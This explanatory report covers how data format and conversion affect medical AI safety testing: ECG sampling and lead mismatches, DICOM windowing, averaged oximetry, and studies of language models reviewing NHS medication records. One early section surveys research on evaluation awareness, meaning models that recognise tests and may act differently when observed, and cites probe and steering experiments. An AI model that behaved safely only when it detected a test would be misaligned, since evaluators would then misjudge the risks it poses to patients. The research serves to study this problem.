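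The reminders to verify information or escalate the problem may have worked partly by pointing to the right option, because the safe options often included those actions. The benefit could be smaller for a model writing free text, which would have to work out what to verify and whom to call. It could also vary from run to run. Nordqvist reports that all ten answers fell in the same category in only 80.4% of repeated groups, and that some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices.

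### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

A safety reminder next to four lettered options might also let a model recognise that the case is a test. Safety researchers worry about this ability, called evaluation awareness, because a model could behave well only when it detects a test.

Researchers can ask a model to judge whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) did this with 12 models and 13 benchmarks and found an AUROC above 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Researchers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses many cases. Models that do not write out their reasoning make such remarks less than 1% of the time, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

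A third method uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

It is unclear how much evaluation awareness increases with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on 15 models and found a steady increase with size. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to classify transcripts and found only a weak trend, with AUROC rising by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Training a model to follow instructions made more difference, raising AUROC by between 0.05 and 0.17. The two papers' results may differ because their methods measure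 different things.

### Rewriting test prompts to look real

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, making the test more realistic should change its behaviour. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* with 371 role-play scenarios, each of which gave the model a character and a situation. They used a probe from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) to score how realistic each prompt looked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rewrote each prompt in seven ways to make it more natural, and the researchers kept the version that scored as most realistic. Six models answered the original and rewritten prompts, and other models labelled each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

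The workshop version of *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports that realistic wording raised honesty by 5.3% and refusals by 6.4%, and cut deception by 12.4%. A later version reports effects about twice as large, with honesty up 12.6 percentage points, refusals up 12.8 points and deception down 25.5 points. In both versions, the models behaved better when the prompts looked more real, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test. A developer relying on the original prompts would have underestimated these models' honesty.

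The rewriting often seems to have changed the task as well. In the paper's example, the original prompt has the model play an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague and write the employee's next line, so a deceptive line fits the role. In the rewritten prompt, a user who wants a promotion asks how to damage a colleague's reputation. The model would now be helping a real person hurt someone, which is an obvious reason to refuse whether or not it suspects a test.

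The share of prompts that the probe classed as realistic also rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%, so nearly three-quarters of the rewritten prompts still looked like tests. Such a small rise is unlikely to explain the whole 25-point fall in deception. The switch from acting to advising seems a more likely cause of much of it, although Xiong and colleagues checked all 371 rewrites by hand and judged that they kept the original intent.

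### Recognition, behaviour and format

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, keeping each request the same while adding a sentence about the situation. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. The first drop is consistent with models behaving better in tests, but a model that was careful only in tests should have complied more often when told the situation was real. Perhaps any sign that the answer matters makes these models more cautious. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in one case.

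Models that were better at spotting tests tended to be less affected by the added sentences, with a correlation of −0.79. This was the only statistically significant correlation of the 15 between the study's measures. A high score for evaluation awareness is therefore not enough to show that a model's safety results are misleading.

There is some direct evidence that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B to resemble its activity during a test, the model complied with harmful requests more often. Shifting the activity towards that seen in real use made the model safer, and random changes of the same size had no such effect. These results point in the same direction as the rewriting experiment, but they come from one small model from 2024.

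Much of what looks like a model recognising a test may only be a response to the prompt's format. Most test prompts follow a rigid template, unlike most real requests, so a probe can tell them apart by format alone. Devbunova (2026) checked this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* using ordinary user requests put into benchmark format and conversational text from a test dataset. The table shows how often two probes of Llama-3.1-8B classed each kind of prompt as a test.

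| Prompt | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test question, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test item, conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the probe responded almost entirely to the template. Rewriting requests in formal academic language without a template had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than tone. Training on all four kinds of prompt largely fixed the errors. But all the conversational test items came from one dataset, so the improved probe may have learned to recognise that dataset rather than signs of testing in general.

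Nayan and colleagues used the same design to ask models directly whether they were seeing a test, and the best model's AUROC was only 0.622. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 under this design, which is close to guessing. The lettered template at the centre of the ChatGPT Health triage dispute could make a model appear to recognise a test when it is only reacting to the layout.

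### Separating the explanations in medicine

There appears to be no published test of evaluation awareness on medical cases. The abstract of *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists behaviour that shifts with prompt design as a difficulty of testing, but does not mention evaluation awareness. A hospital therefore has to guess from general research whether its model treats test patients differently from real ones.

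Devbunova's design would also work for patient cases. Researchers could write each case as a vignette and again in the hospital's export format, keeping the facts the same. They would then present each version once with signs of a test, such as a request to answer for grading, and once with signs of ordinary use. The table shows harm rates that three invented models might produce.

| Invented model | Vignette, signs of a test | Vignette, signs of live use | Export, signs of a test | Export, signs of live use |
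|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by format only | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Affected by signs of testing only | 2% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Recognises tests but behaves the same | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A study that compares an ordinary vignette test with live use measures only the first and last columns. The first two models would look identical in that study, since both have 2% in the first column and 6% in the last, although one needs a better conversion of its records and the other needs different training.

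The researchers would also have to ask each model whether the input was a test, in a separate conversation so that the question did not reveal that the model was being tested. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the third model recognised the tests and behaved the same anyway, or did not recognise them.

A clear difference between the columns would not prove that the model's recognition of a test was the cause, because a phrase such as "this is a real patient" might make a model more careful for other reasons. To help separate these explanations, researchers could compare the phrase with "a grader will assess this" and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. With an open model, they could also alter the internal activity associated with tests, using random changes as a control. If altering that activity removed the difference in harm rates while the input stayed the same, recognition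 would be the best explanation.

The second invented model also shows a weakness of the paired format test. Its harm rate is 2% on both vignettes and exports when they look like tests. The recommendations could match for every patient, and the hospital would then calculate a low limit on live harm, but the rate in real use would be 6%. Testing more pairs would not help, because the calculation assumes the model responds to the live half of each pair as it would to a real patient.

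## Signals, images and readings from medical devices

Heart traces, scans and oxygen readings pass through several programs between the patient's body and the model. Each program can change the numbers, often in ways nobody would notice by looking at the result. Sometimes the software then rejects the file or leaves the result blank, so staff know that something went wrong. In other cases, the system gives a normal-looking answer based on faulty input.

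### From sensor to model

For a standard ECG, a technician sticks ten electrodes to the patient, and the machine combines their voltages into 12 traces called leads. Each lead shows the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. The machine samples the voltages at a fixed rate, often 500 times a second (500 Hz), and filters out interference. One program then exports the samples to a file, and another prepares the file for the model.

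ECG models differ in the sampling rate and voltage unit they require. *AI-ECG-derived biological age as a predictor of mortality* resampled its recordings from 500 to 400 Hz and converted microvolts to millivolts before running a model that estimates age. Without the resampling, the model would treat one second of data as 1.25 seconds. A heart rate of 100 would appear as 80, and a main spike lasting 100 milliseconds would appear to last 125, which is over the usual limit of 120. Without the unit conversion, every voltage would be 1,000 times too large, but a simple range check would catch that.

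A lower sampling rate does not always harm performance. *ECGXtract* (2025) reports that a model measured ECG features almost equally well at 100 Hz and at a higher rate. But the method of conversion matters. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm*, researchers reduced 1,000 Hz recordings to 500 Hz by discarding every second sample. Unless a filter has already removed frequencies above 250 Hz, discarding samples makes them appear as lower frequencies, so interference at 300 Hz would appear at 200 Hz. ECG machines usually remove most of these frequencies, so the effect was probably small.

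Filters can also change the trace. The ECG-recording stethoscope in *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* removes electrical hum and any drift slower than 0.5 Hz. This steadies the trace, but a filter at 0.5 Hz can distort the ST segment, which doctors check for signs of a heart attack.

| Step | Possible fault | Loud or silent |
|---|---|---|
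| Sampling | The model assumes the wrong rate | Silent |
| Filtering | A manufacturer's software update changes the filter | Silent |
| Compression | The export discards fine detail | Silent |
| Units | The model reads microvolts as millivolts | Loud if the software checks the range |
| Missing stretches | The software fills a gap with zeros or joins its two ends | Usually silent |
| Timestamps | The device's clock differs from the hospital's | Silent |
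| File type | The model's software cannot open the file | Loud |

### Hospital models on single-lead devices

Watches, handheld recorders and skin patches usually record only one or two ECG leads. Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, tested seven published 12-lead models on hospital recordings with leads removed, which kept the patients and the remaining traces the same. The models' average AUROCs over 24 tests ranged from 0.860 to 0.897 with all 12 leads, and from 0.527 to 0.747 with only lead I, the one handheld devices typically record.

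Most of this loss may reflect missing information, but some of it comes from format. Six of the seven models require 12 leads as input, so software fills the missing leads with zeros, which look like flat lines. Coppola and colleagues' own model, RELAY, can also run with the missing leads left out. Filling those leads with zeros instead lowered its AUROC by 0.029 to 0.062 on the same patients. The zeros didn't change the information about the patient, so format alone caused this part of the loss.

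The models' performance also depended on which input received the trace. A skin patch's lead matches none of the standard 12, so the researchers tried its trace in every input position. A bad choice of position would not trigger an error message, but one model's AUROC ranged from 0.500 to 0.820 across positions. Another model's specificity for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, ranged from 7.0% to 94.9% at a fixed threshold.

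The most worrying results came from reusing thresholds on a different device. Coppola and colleagues set each model's threshold to give 90% specificity on 12-lead hospital recordings, then applied it unchanged to recordings from a real handheld device. Four models flagged nearly everyone as having atrial fibrillation, and the other three each detected at most 11.0% of the recordings that showed it.

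One of the seven, ECG-JEPA, had an AUROC of 0.876 for atrial fibrillation on the handheld recordings, so it usually scored recordings with the condition higher than those without it. But at the hospital threshold, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was about 50%, no better than guessing. Resetting the threshold using single-lead inputs raised this to 79.9% without retraining. RELAY did better at the hospital threshold, with a sensitivity of 98.7%, but it wrongly flagged 58.6% of the recordings without atrial fibrillation.

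Despite these results, a model may still work with one or two leads. In a 2021 research competition that Coppola and colleagues describe, scores differed by less than 2% between 12 leads and two. The competitors knew in advance which leads they would get and trained their models for them. A hospital that buys a 12-lead model and connects it to a handheld recorder is using a model that wasn't trained for that recorder's leads.

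### Digital traces, printouts and photographs

Many hospitals keep old ECGs only on paper or as pictures. In *A comparison of artificial intelligence–enhanced electrocardiography approaches*, Sau, Zeidaabadi and colleagues (2024) built three models to predict how long patients would live, using either the digital signal, a signal recovered from a picture of the ECG, or the picture itself. According to a letter by Ray (2025), *Comparison of artificial intelligence–enhanced electrocardiography approaches*, both picture-based models were as accurate as the digital-signal model. A picture can evidently hold enough information for this task, but each model was tested on the same format it had trained on.

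A model can do much worse on a format it was not trained on. In *Masked Training for Robust Arrhythmia Detection from Digitalized Multiple Layout ECG Images* (2025), a model for digital signals had an AUROC of 0.703 on signals recovered from hospital ECG images, while a model designed for recovered signals reached 0.893.

*Robust Transfer Learning for Paper ECG Recognition* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of damage by drawing each ECG as a clean printout, then adding four levels of simulated rotation, blur, stains and noise. The table shows the models' AUROCs for detecting structural heart disease, such as a faulty valve, after training on 10% of the labelled data.

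| Model | Clean printout | Damage level 2 | Damage level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobECG-CL | 0.738 | 0.734 | 0.715 |
| MoCo | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| GEM | 0.792 | 0.775 | 0.721 |
| PULSE | 0.793 | 0.774 | 0.726 |

The best model for digital signals scored 0.795, so using clean printouts instead barely lowered performance on this task. The gap was larger for predicting the patient's sex, where the best AUROC was 0.866 from digital signals and 0.822 from clean printouts. Lower resolution may be one reason. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so if a ten-second trace filled the whole width, each pixel would cover about 45 milliseconds, while a 500 Hz signal has a sample every 2 milliseconds.

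A hospital that compared MoCo with RobECG-CL on clean printouts would choose MoCo, which did much worse on badly damaged ones. But on 312 real scans from a Chinese hospital, the two were nearly equal, with average AUROCs of 0.767 and 0.765 for the 12 most common diagnoses. The simulated damage may have been more severe than any a flatbed scanner causes. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that some damaged pictures may have lost the features needed for a diagnosis, which no model could recover.

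Phone photographs may reduce model performance less than the worst simulations suggest. *Image based artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram prediction of incident atrial fibrillation* (Zeidaabadi, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports a c-statistic (equivalent to the AUROC here) of 0.754 on ECG pictures and 0.736 on phone photographs. The two sets may have come from different patients, so differences in case mix could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of photographing.

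Software that recovers the signal also does better with scans than with photographs. *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* (2025) reports correlations with the original signal of 0.987 for scans, and 0.947 and 0.935 for photographs from two phones. Correlation is a risky measure of safety because it is unaffected by scale. If the software misread the grid and halved every voltage, the correlation would not change, but a patient with thickened heart muscle might seem healthy.

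A hospital that has ECGs only as pictures must also decide whether to recover the signal from them. *Benchmarking Signal Reconstruction Pipelines Against Direct Visual Feature Extraction for Digitized ECGs* (2026) supports recovering it, reporting an average error in estimated age of 9.09 years from recovered signals and more than 14.30 years directly from pictures. Sau and colleagues found no such gap, possibly because they trained on over a million ECGs.

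### ECGs given to language models

Some language models accept both the ECG signal and a picture of it. In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GEM, a model in the table above, with one of the two missing. The pictures were made from the signals, so they added no information about the patient, but GEM's diagnosis score still fell by up to 28% without them, from 74.7 to about 54. The researchers trained their own model, ECG-R1, with one input randomly removed. Its score fell less when an input was missing, and with either input alone it still beat GEM with both.

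Jin and colleagues also compared the reports GEM wrote from the signal alone with those it wrote from the picture alone. The overlap in wording was 0.43, where 1 means identical. This is not a discordance rate, because contradictory findings such as "atrial fibrillation" and "no atrial fibrillation" overlap heavily, and two correct reports can use quite different words.

General-purpose models scored too low for a format comparison to be useful. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 31.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.4. Both have successors, which may do better.

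*Signal, Image, or Symbolic* (Han, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained on ECGs as signals, pictures or strings of symbols, and symbols gave the best results most often. But the pictures kept the absolute voltage, while the researchers removed it from the signals and symbol strings by rescaling each one to its own minimum and maximum. The ranking could therefore be different for conditions that doctors diagnose partly from voltage.

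### Machines from different manufacturers

Manufacturers filter ECGs differently, but models can often work across manufacturers. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* describes models for several diseases that researchers developed on data from GE's ECG management system and successfully tested on data from another company's. This is good evidence that a change of vendor does not necessarily ruin a model's ranking of patients, but weaker evidence on whether the original threshold still works.

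*Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* (Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a commercial model that detects weak pumping of the heart. The 1,820 women in the study were pregnant or had recently given birth, and their ECGs came from GE, Philips and Bionet machines. Overall, the older version had an AUROC of 0.865 and the newer one had an AUROC of 0.925.

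The software failed visibly on 57 ECGs, giving no result, usually because the voltage was outside the accepted range. It also failed silently at the site in Pakistan, which used only Bionet machines. The AUROC there was 0.887, but the sensitivity was only 22.2%. The software identified 4 of the 18 affected women and gave the other 14 a negative result that looked like any other.

Every Bionet recording came from Pakistan, where the women were also the youngest in the study, so this result can't be attributed to the machine rather than the site or the patients. With 18 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

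Recording the same women on two machines would help, but repeat ECGs differ even on one machine. *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions* studied an ECG machine that sorts people into four levels of risk for atrial fibrillation. The risk level changed by more than one step in 5% of people who had a repeat ECG within 4 minutes, and in 13% over 15 minutes. A comparison of machines therefore needs repeat recordings on the same machine, just as a test of a language model needs repeated runs.

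### What scans lose in conversion

Hospitals store scans in DICOM, a format that holds the image and instructions for displaying it. A DICOM pixel commonly has 12 to 16 bits, enough for 4,096 to 65,536 levels of brightness. A pixel in an ordinary greyscale JPEG has 8 bits, enough for 256 levels.

CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units (HU). Air is −1,000, water is 0, and the full scale can span 4,000 units or more. If a program spread 4,000 HU over 256 gray levels, each level would cover about 16 HU. Fresh blood is only about 30 HU denser than brain tissue, so a bleed would be about two levels lighter than its surroundings.

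Programs usually avoid this by exporting only part of the scale, called a window. The abdominal window in *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* runs from −135 to 215 HU. Each shade covers only 1.4 HU, but everything below the window turns black, including nearly all of the lungs. A model given that file could still answer a question about a lung nodule, even though most of the lung detail is missing.

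Saving an image with more brightness levels does not restore intensities outside the display window, the range shown on the screen. *QICOM* (2026) describes imaging software that can export files with 65,536 levels, but those levels cover only the display window. The software's developers consider these files suitable for figures, not for measurement.

More grey levels can help a model when the intensity window is wide enough. *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection* reports that a model did worse on mammograms converted to 8-bit files, and that using 16-bit files restored its performance.

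A conversion can also swap an image's light and dark areas or change its overall brightness. *Zero-shot large vision-language model prompting for automated bone identification* (2026) describes a script that prepared X-rays of archaeological skeletons. Some DICOM files store brightness values in reverse, so the script made sure that bone was bright in every image. A radiologist would notice a reversed image immediately, but a model might not. The script then rescaled each image so that its brightest pixel was white. In a living patient, that pixel could be part of a metal implant, and the rest of the image would then be darker than the same anatomy without an implant.

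An image that looks fine to a doctor may still worsen a model's performance. *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance* concludes that compressing microscope slide images during conversion poses minimal risk when people examine them, but recommends carefully re-evaluating any model that has not been exposed to such files.

Photographing a screen or film adds glare, tilt and blur. In 2021, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that eight chest X-ray models all did significantly worse on smartphone photographs than on the original images, although only three did significantly worse than radiologists on the photographs.

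Scanner settings can have similar effects before any conversion. If a 2 mm nodule of 30 HU lies in lung tissue of −850 HU, a 5 mm slice averages the two to about −500 HU, so the nodule looks much fainter. A model tested on thin slices might miss it.

### When the format reveals the diagnosis

Format can also inflate a test score if it differs between the patient groups that a model has to tell apart. *A Wearable ECG Device for Differentiating Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (2026) reports a method for telling an inherited thickening of the heart muscle from thickening with other causes. The ECGs of patients with the inherited disease came from paper, with 2.5 seconds per lead, while the others were digital and lasted ten seconds. A model could therefore have scored well by detecting which ECGs came from paper.

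The researchers tested the effect of printing and scanning by simulating both on 30 digital recordings. The average value of their main index moved from −3.52 to −3.28, a small change compared with the variation between patients. This is reassuring, but a simulation may miss effects of a real printer and scanner.

A set of chest CT images in *Quality-Gated CycleGAN with Frequency-Split Composition for Structure-Constrained Contrast-Like Enhancement* had a similar problem. The images from patients with a blood clot in the lungs were JPEGs, while the normal ones were in a lossless format, and the two groups also used different window settings. A model trained on such files could learn to detect JPEG compression. It would then score very well in a test on the same collection, but would flag every patient as having a clot in a hospital that exports only JPEGs.

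### Rejected images in Thai clinics

A visible failure is usually safer than an unnoticed one, but someone has to deal with it. Google learned this when clinics in Thailand began using its system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which rejected images that were too poor to grade. In 2020 Beede and colleagues at Google reported that the system had rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months.

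Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough. When the system rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Some patients had to take more time off work and travel a long way. Rejecting poor images was a sensible safety feature, but it gave the clinics extra work and made some patients travel needlessly.

Rejections can also make a published result look better than it is. *AI-ECG-derived biological age* excluded 45,510 of 234,943 recordings (19%) for misplaced leads, short recordings and other technical errors. Suppose a system rejects the images of 20 out of 100 patients with a disease and detects it in 76 of the other 80. Its reported sensitivity would be 95%, but it would have found the disease in only 76% of the patients. Adedinsewo and colleagues handled this well by including an analysis that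 counted every rejected ECG as an error.

### How averages hide a fall in oxygen

Bedside monitors produce more readings than most records can usefully hold, so software often stores averages. A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, estimates what percentage of the haemoglobin in the blood is carrying oxygen. Suppose it gives one reading a minute. The patient's oxygen is 96% for 54 minutes, falls to a dangerously low 78% for six minutes, then returns to 96% for the rest of the day.

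| Data the system receives | Value | Below an alert threshold of 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest one-minute reading | 78% | Yes |
| Average for the hour | (54 × 96 + 6 × 78) ÷ 60 = 94.2% | No |
| Average for the day | (23 × 96 + 94.2) ÷ 24 = 95.9% | No |

The fall would have to last more than 20 minutes to bring the hourly average below 90%. No model could detect the six-minute fall from the average alone. The failure gives no warning because 94.2% is a plausible reading.

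Storing the lowest reading as well would help, but it would create false alarms, because a clip that slips off the finger can also produce a low reading. Storing the number of minutes below 90% and a measure of signal quality would help staff tell a slipped clip from a real drop in oxygen.

Sending a language model all 1,440 readings from the day would preserve the fall, but the model might miss it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 often miscounted events in much shorter records, even when the vital signs were in structured fields. Ordinary software can count the minutes below 90% exactly and give the model the result.

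### Errors from the sensor itself

Even a complete series of readings is misleading if the sensor is wrong. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and they tend to read too high in people with darker skin. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings of 92% to 96% with blood samples from the same patients. The true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

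A paired format test cannot detect this error, because the minute-by-minute readings and the hourly average both contain it. Finding the error requires an independent measurement, such as a blood sample. Fixing it requires a better sensor or a correction rather than a new export format.

### A decade of Apple Watch data

In January 2026 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave an early version of ChatGPT Health ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 6 million heartbeat measurements. It graded his heart health F. His doctor disagreed and considered his risk of a heart attack very low. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted his column about this as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). The column describes one person's experience, so it can show how such a system might fail but not how often.

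After Fowler connected medical records, the grade rose to D. But when Fowler repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B, so random variation, rather than the extra information, could explain the whole change. Anthropic's Claude's grades varied less, from C to B−. OpenAI could not reproduce the large swings, and said that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently in each conversation.

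Some of the problems came from the measurements. ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring VO2 max properly requires a treadmill and a mask. Independent researchers have found that the watch can underestimate it by an average of 13%.

Fowler's resting heart rate also changed sharply with each new watch, which suggests that the devices measured it differently. ChatGPT treated these changes as real. If a daily summary left out the watch model, ChatGPT would have no way to tell a new watch from a change in health. If the summary included it, ChatGPT could notice the switch but would still have to take it into account.

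MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* contrasts the column with a favourable account from Amy Gleason, a US health official whose daughter has a rare disease. The two accounts differ in the patient, the data and the questions, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT handles medical records better than watch data.

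## Tests on real records and observation of systems in use

Real records contain old prescriptions, unexplained gaps and thousands of irrelevant entries. Researchers can run a system on stored records without affecting anyone's care, or they can observe it while clinicians use it. Both methods measure the system's safety in one organisation's format. Few researchers add a paired test that presents the same cases in different formats.

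### Medication reviews from coded NHS records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on medication reviews, in which a clinician normally checks whether a patient's drugs are still safe and necessary. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. The researchers chose 300 patients from the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, then excluded 23 because of data problems. A program turned each patient's coded diagnoses, prescriptions and test results into text in date order. The exported records contained no free-text notes.

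The model had to list any medication problems and propose a specific action. A clinician with expertise in medication safety then graded its answers for the remaining 277 patients.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Clinician found a problem that needed action | 206 |
| Of these, model flagged a problem | 206 |
| Of these, model identified every problem correctly | 121 |
| Of these, model also proposed the right action | 71 |
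| Clinician found no problem that needed action | 71 |
| Of these, model flagged nothing | 59 |

Sensitivity was 100% and specificity 83.1%, but the whole answer was right for only 130 patients (46.9%), including the 59 who needed no change. Of the 206 patients with a problem, only 34% got a fully correct review. The researchers deliberately picked many high-risk patients, so the rates in an ordinary practice would differ.

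Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures in 148 patients into five types:

- Overconfidence (51 failures). The model advised withholding methotrexate because it interacted with a painkiller, without suggesting that anyone ask the specialist first. Stopping methotrexate could have caused a serious disease to relapse.
- Applying guidelines without considering the patient (49). A frail 80-year-old with heart failure had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them.
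- Misunderstanding how British healthcare works (30). A patient had prescriptions for ramipril 2.5 mg and ramipril 1.25 mg. The model called this a duplication, but no single tablet contains the 3.75 mg she needed.
- Factual errors (25). The model thought that Monomil XL, a brand of angina tablet, contained an unrelated blood-thinning drug, and in another case that it was an opioid.
- Unsafe steps towards a sensible goal (23). The model advised a patient to stop her contraceptive pill first and discuss alternatives afterwards.

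The ramipril error has the clearest link to input format. A vignette writer would probably have put "ramipril 3.75 mg daily", which leaves nothing to misread. The model made the error even though the prompt stated that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

Some of the overconfidence may come from the required answer format. The prompt asked for decisive actions such as "Stop diltiazem" and allowed a referral to a specialist only if the model also stated what needed to happen. This left little room for cautious advice, as did the lettered answers in the ChatGPT Health dispute.

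A clinician also judged how much harm the faulty advice would have caused if followed. Most failures would have caused no harm (48.3%) or mild harm (43.5%), while 7.5% would have caused moderate harm and one could have caused severe harm. These percentages fit a total of 147 failures, not 178, which implies that 12 failures could have caused at least moderate harm. If each of those involved a different patient, that is about 4% of patients.

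### What the reviewing clinician could not see

The clinician who graded the answers saw only the coded profile given to the model, so they could have accepted as safe advice that ignored an uncoded drug reaction, or rejected advice that the full notes would have supported. A note might have explained why the frail 80-year-old stopped her heart drugs.

The researchers had first tried to use doctors' codes as the right answers. Patients' medicines changed within three months of 30.8% of the reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. These rates were too similar for the codes to be useful for grading, so the researchers turned to a clinician.

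The clinician also saw the model's answers before judging each case, which may have raised agreement. Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient to estimate this effect. They calculated that a new run would match the first run's verdicts for about 88% of patients, yet the clinician agreed with the first run for 95.7%.

The repeated runs also cast doubt on the specificity. Patients the model had not flagged at first stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. At that rate, a second run would correctly leave unflagged about 37 of the 71 patients without a problem, instead of 59, and the specificity would be close to 53%.

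### Original reports and doctors' summaries

The study of 80 patients with a narrowed heart valve compared original reports with summaries, and the models agreed much better with the hospital's specialists when given the summaries. To test whether the models simply lacked knowledge of the treatment guidelines, the study also added guideline text to the original reports. This raised the best model's agreement from 0.22 to 0.40 but barely changed the others. Replacing the reports with summaries helped most models even without the guidelines. Roeschl and colleagues conclude that the form of the input mattered most.

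Two details weaken that conclusion. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* that character-recognition software converted the original reports from PDF to plain text, so any recognition errors would have affected only those reports. The summaries also covered the items in the specialists' meeting protocol, including surgical risk scores, so the models may have received numbers that were hard to find in the reports or absent from them.

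Once someone had extracted these items, a simple flowchart based on the guidelines did about as well as the best language models. Most of the difficulty was apparently in finding the facts rather than choosing the operation. A hospital that pays doctors to write such summaries would therefore gain little from using a language model to choose the operation.

The researchers also counted unclear recommendations as wrong when they calculated agreement, as Novak (2025) points out in *Peer Review of “Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models”*. GPT-3.5 gave such answers in up to 54% of cases. The agreement score therefore did not distinguish a model that asks for more information before heart surgery from one that confidently picks the wrong operation, though the first is safer.

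Individual answers show that original reports can make a model's recommendations worse or better. PaLM 2 recommended the catheter procedure for a low-risk 56-year-old man after inventing frailty and previous heart surgery. GPT-4 correctly cited an enlarged aorta from a scan report as a reason for open surgery. A summary template with no line for that finding would have omitted it.

In 2024 Hager and colleagues tested open models on the records of 2,400 real emergency patients with abdominal diseases such as appendicitis. According to Roeschl and colleagues, the models' diagnoses became more accurate when the researchers withheld relevant information, and the models did poorly when they had to gather the information step by step. Those models are now far out of date, but the result is still a reason to test how much of a record to send, as well as how to lay it out.

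### Finding facts in a long record

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could find facts in real hospital records stored as FHIR. Its 2,931 questions came from health workers and included when a patient last had a phosphate test. The average patient had about 9,000 FHIR entries, which came to 3 million tokens as JSON. No model in the study could read that much at once, so each had to search for the relevant entries. The best system, in which OpenAI's o4-mini could search repeatedly and run its own code, answered 50.0% of the questions correctly.

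For about 24% of the questions, the correct result was that the record contained nothing relevant. This matters for safety because a failed search also returns nothing. If a model searches for a penicillin allergy under the wrong code, it may report that the patient has no known allergy, which looks the same as a correct answer.

Current models would probably score well above 50%. The questions also came from a demonstration set of only about 100 patients, so they are less varied than one would expect from their number. The study did not measure the effect of FHIR itself, but it is a good starting point. Lee and colleagues adapted their questions from a benchmark that stores the same hospital's data in ordinary database tables, so researchers could ask one model the same questions in both formats.

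Results were much better in a Finnish study. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. The records mixed coded entries with long notes in Finnish. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly.

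The Finnish task was easier, partly because the authority that supplied the data had already limited it to information relevant to breast cancer, and the longest records came to about 27,000 tokens. A cancer specialist labelled the answers twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 12.6% of questions on which the two labels disagreed. This made the scoring more reliable but probably removed many of the cases where the record was ambiguous.

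An oncologist reviewed the answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong and found clinically significant errors in 48 of them, or 2.9% of all answers. There were about nine questions per patient, so those errors could have affected up to a quarter of the patients.

The researchers also asked every question in a second wording with the same meaning. Overall accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 94.2%, but in 35 pairs one wording got a right answer and the other a wrong one, and 16 of these wrong answers were clinically significant. The researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input, so random variation cannot explain the differences. The records stayed the same, so this is evidence about how clinicians phrase questions, not about how hospitals store data.

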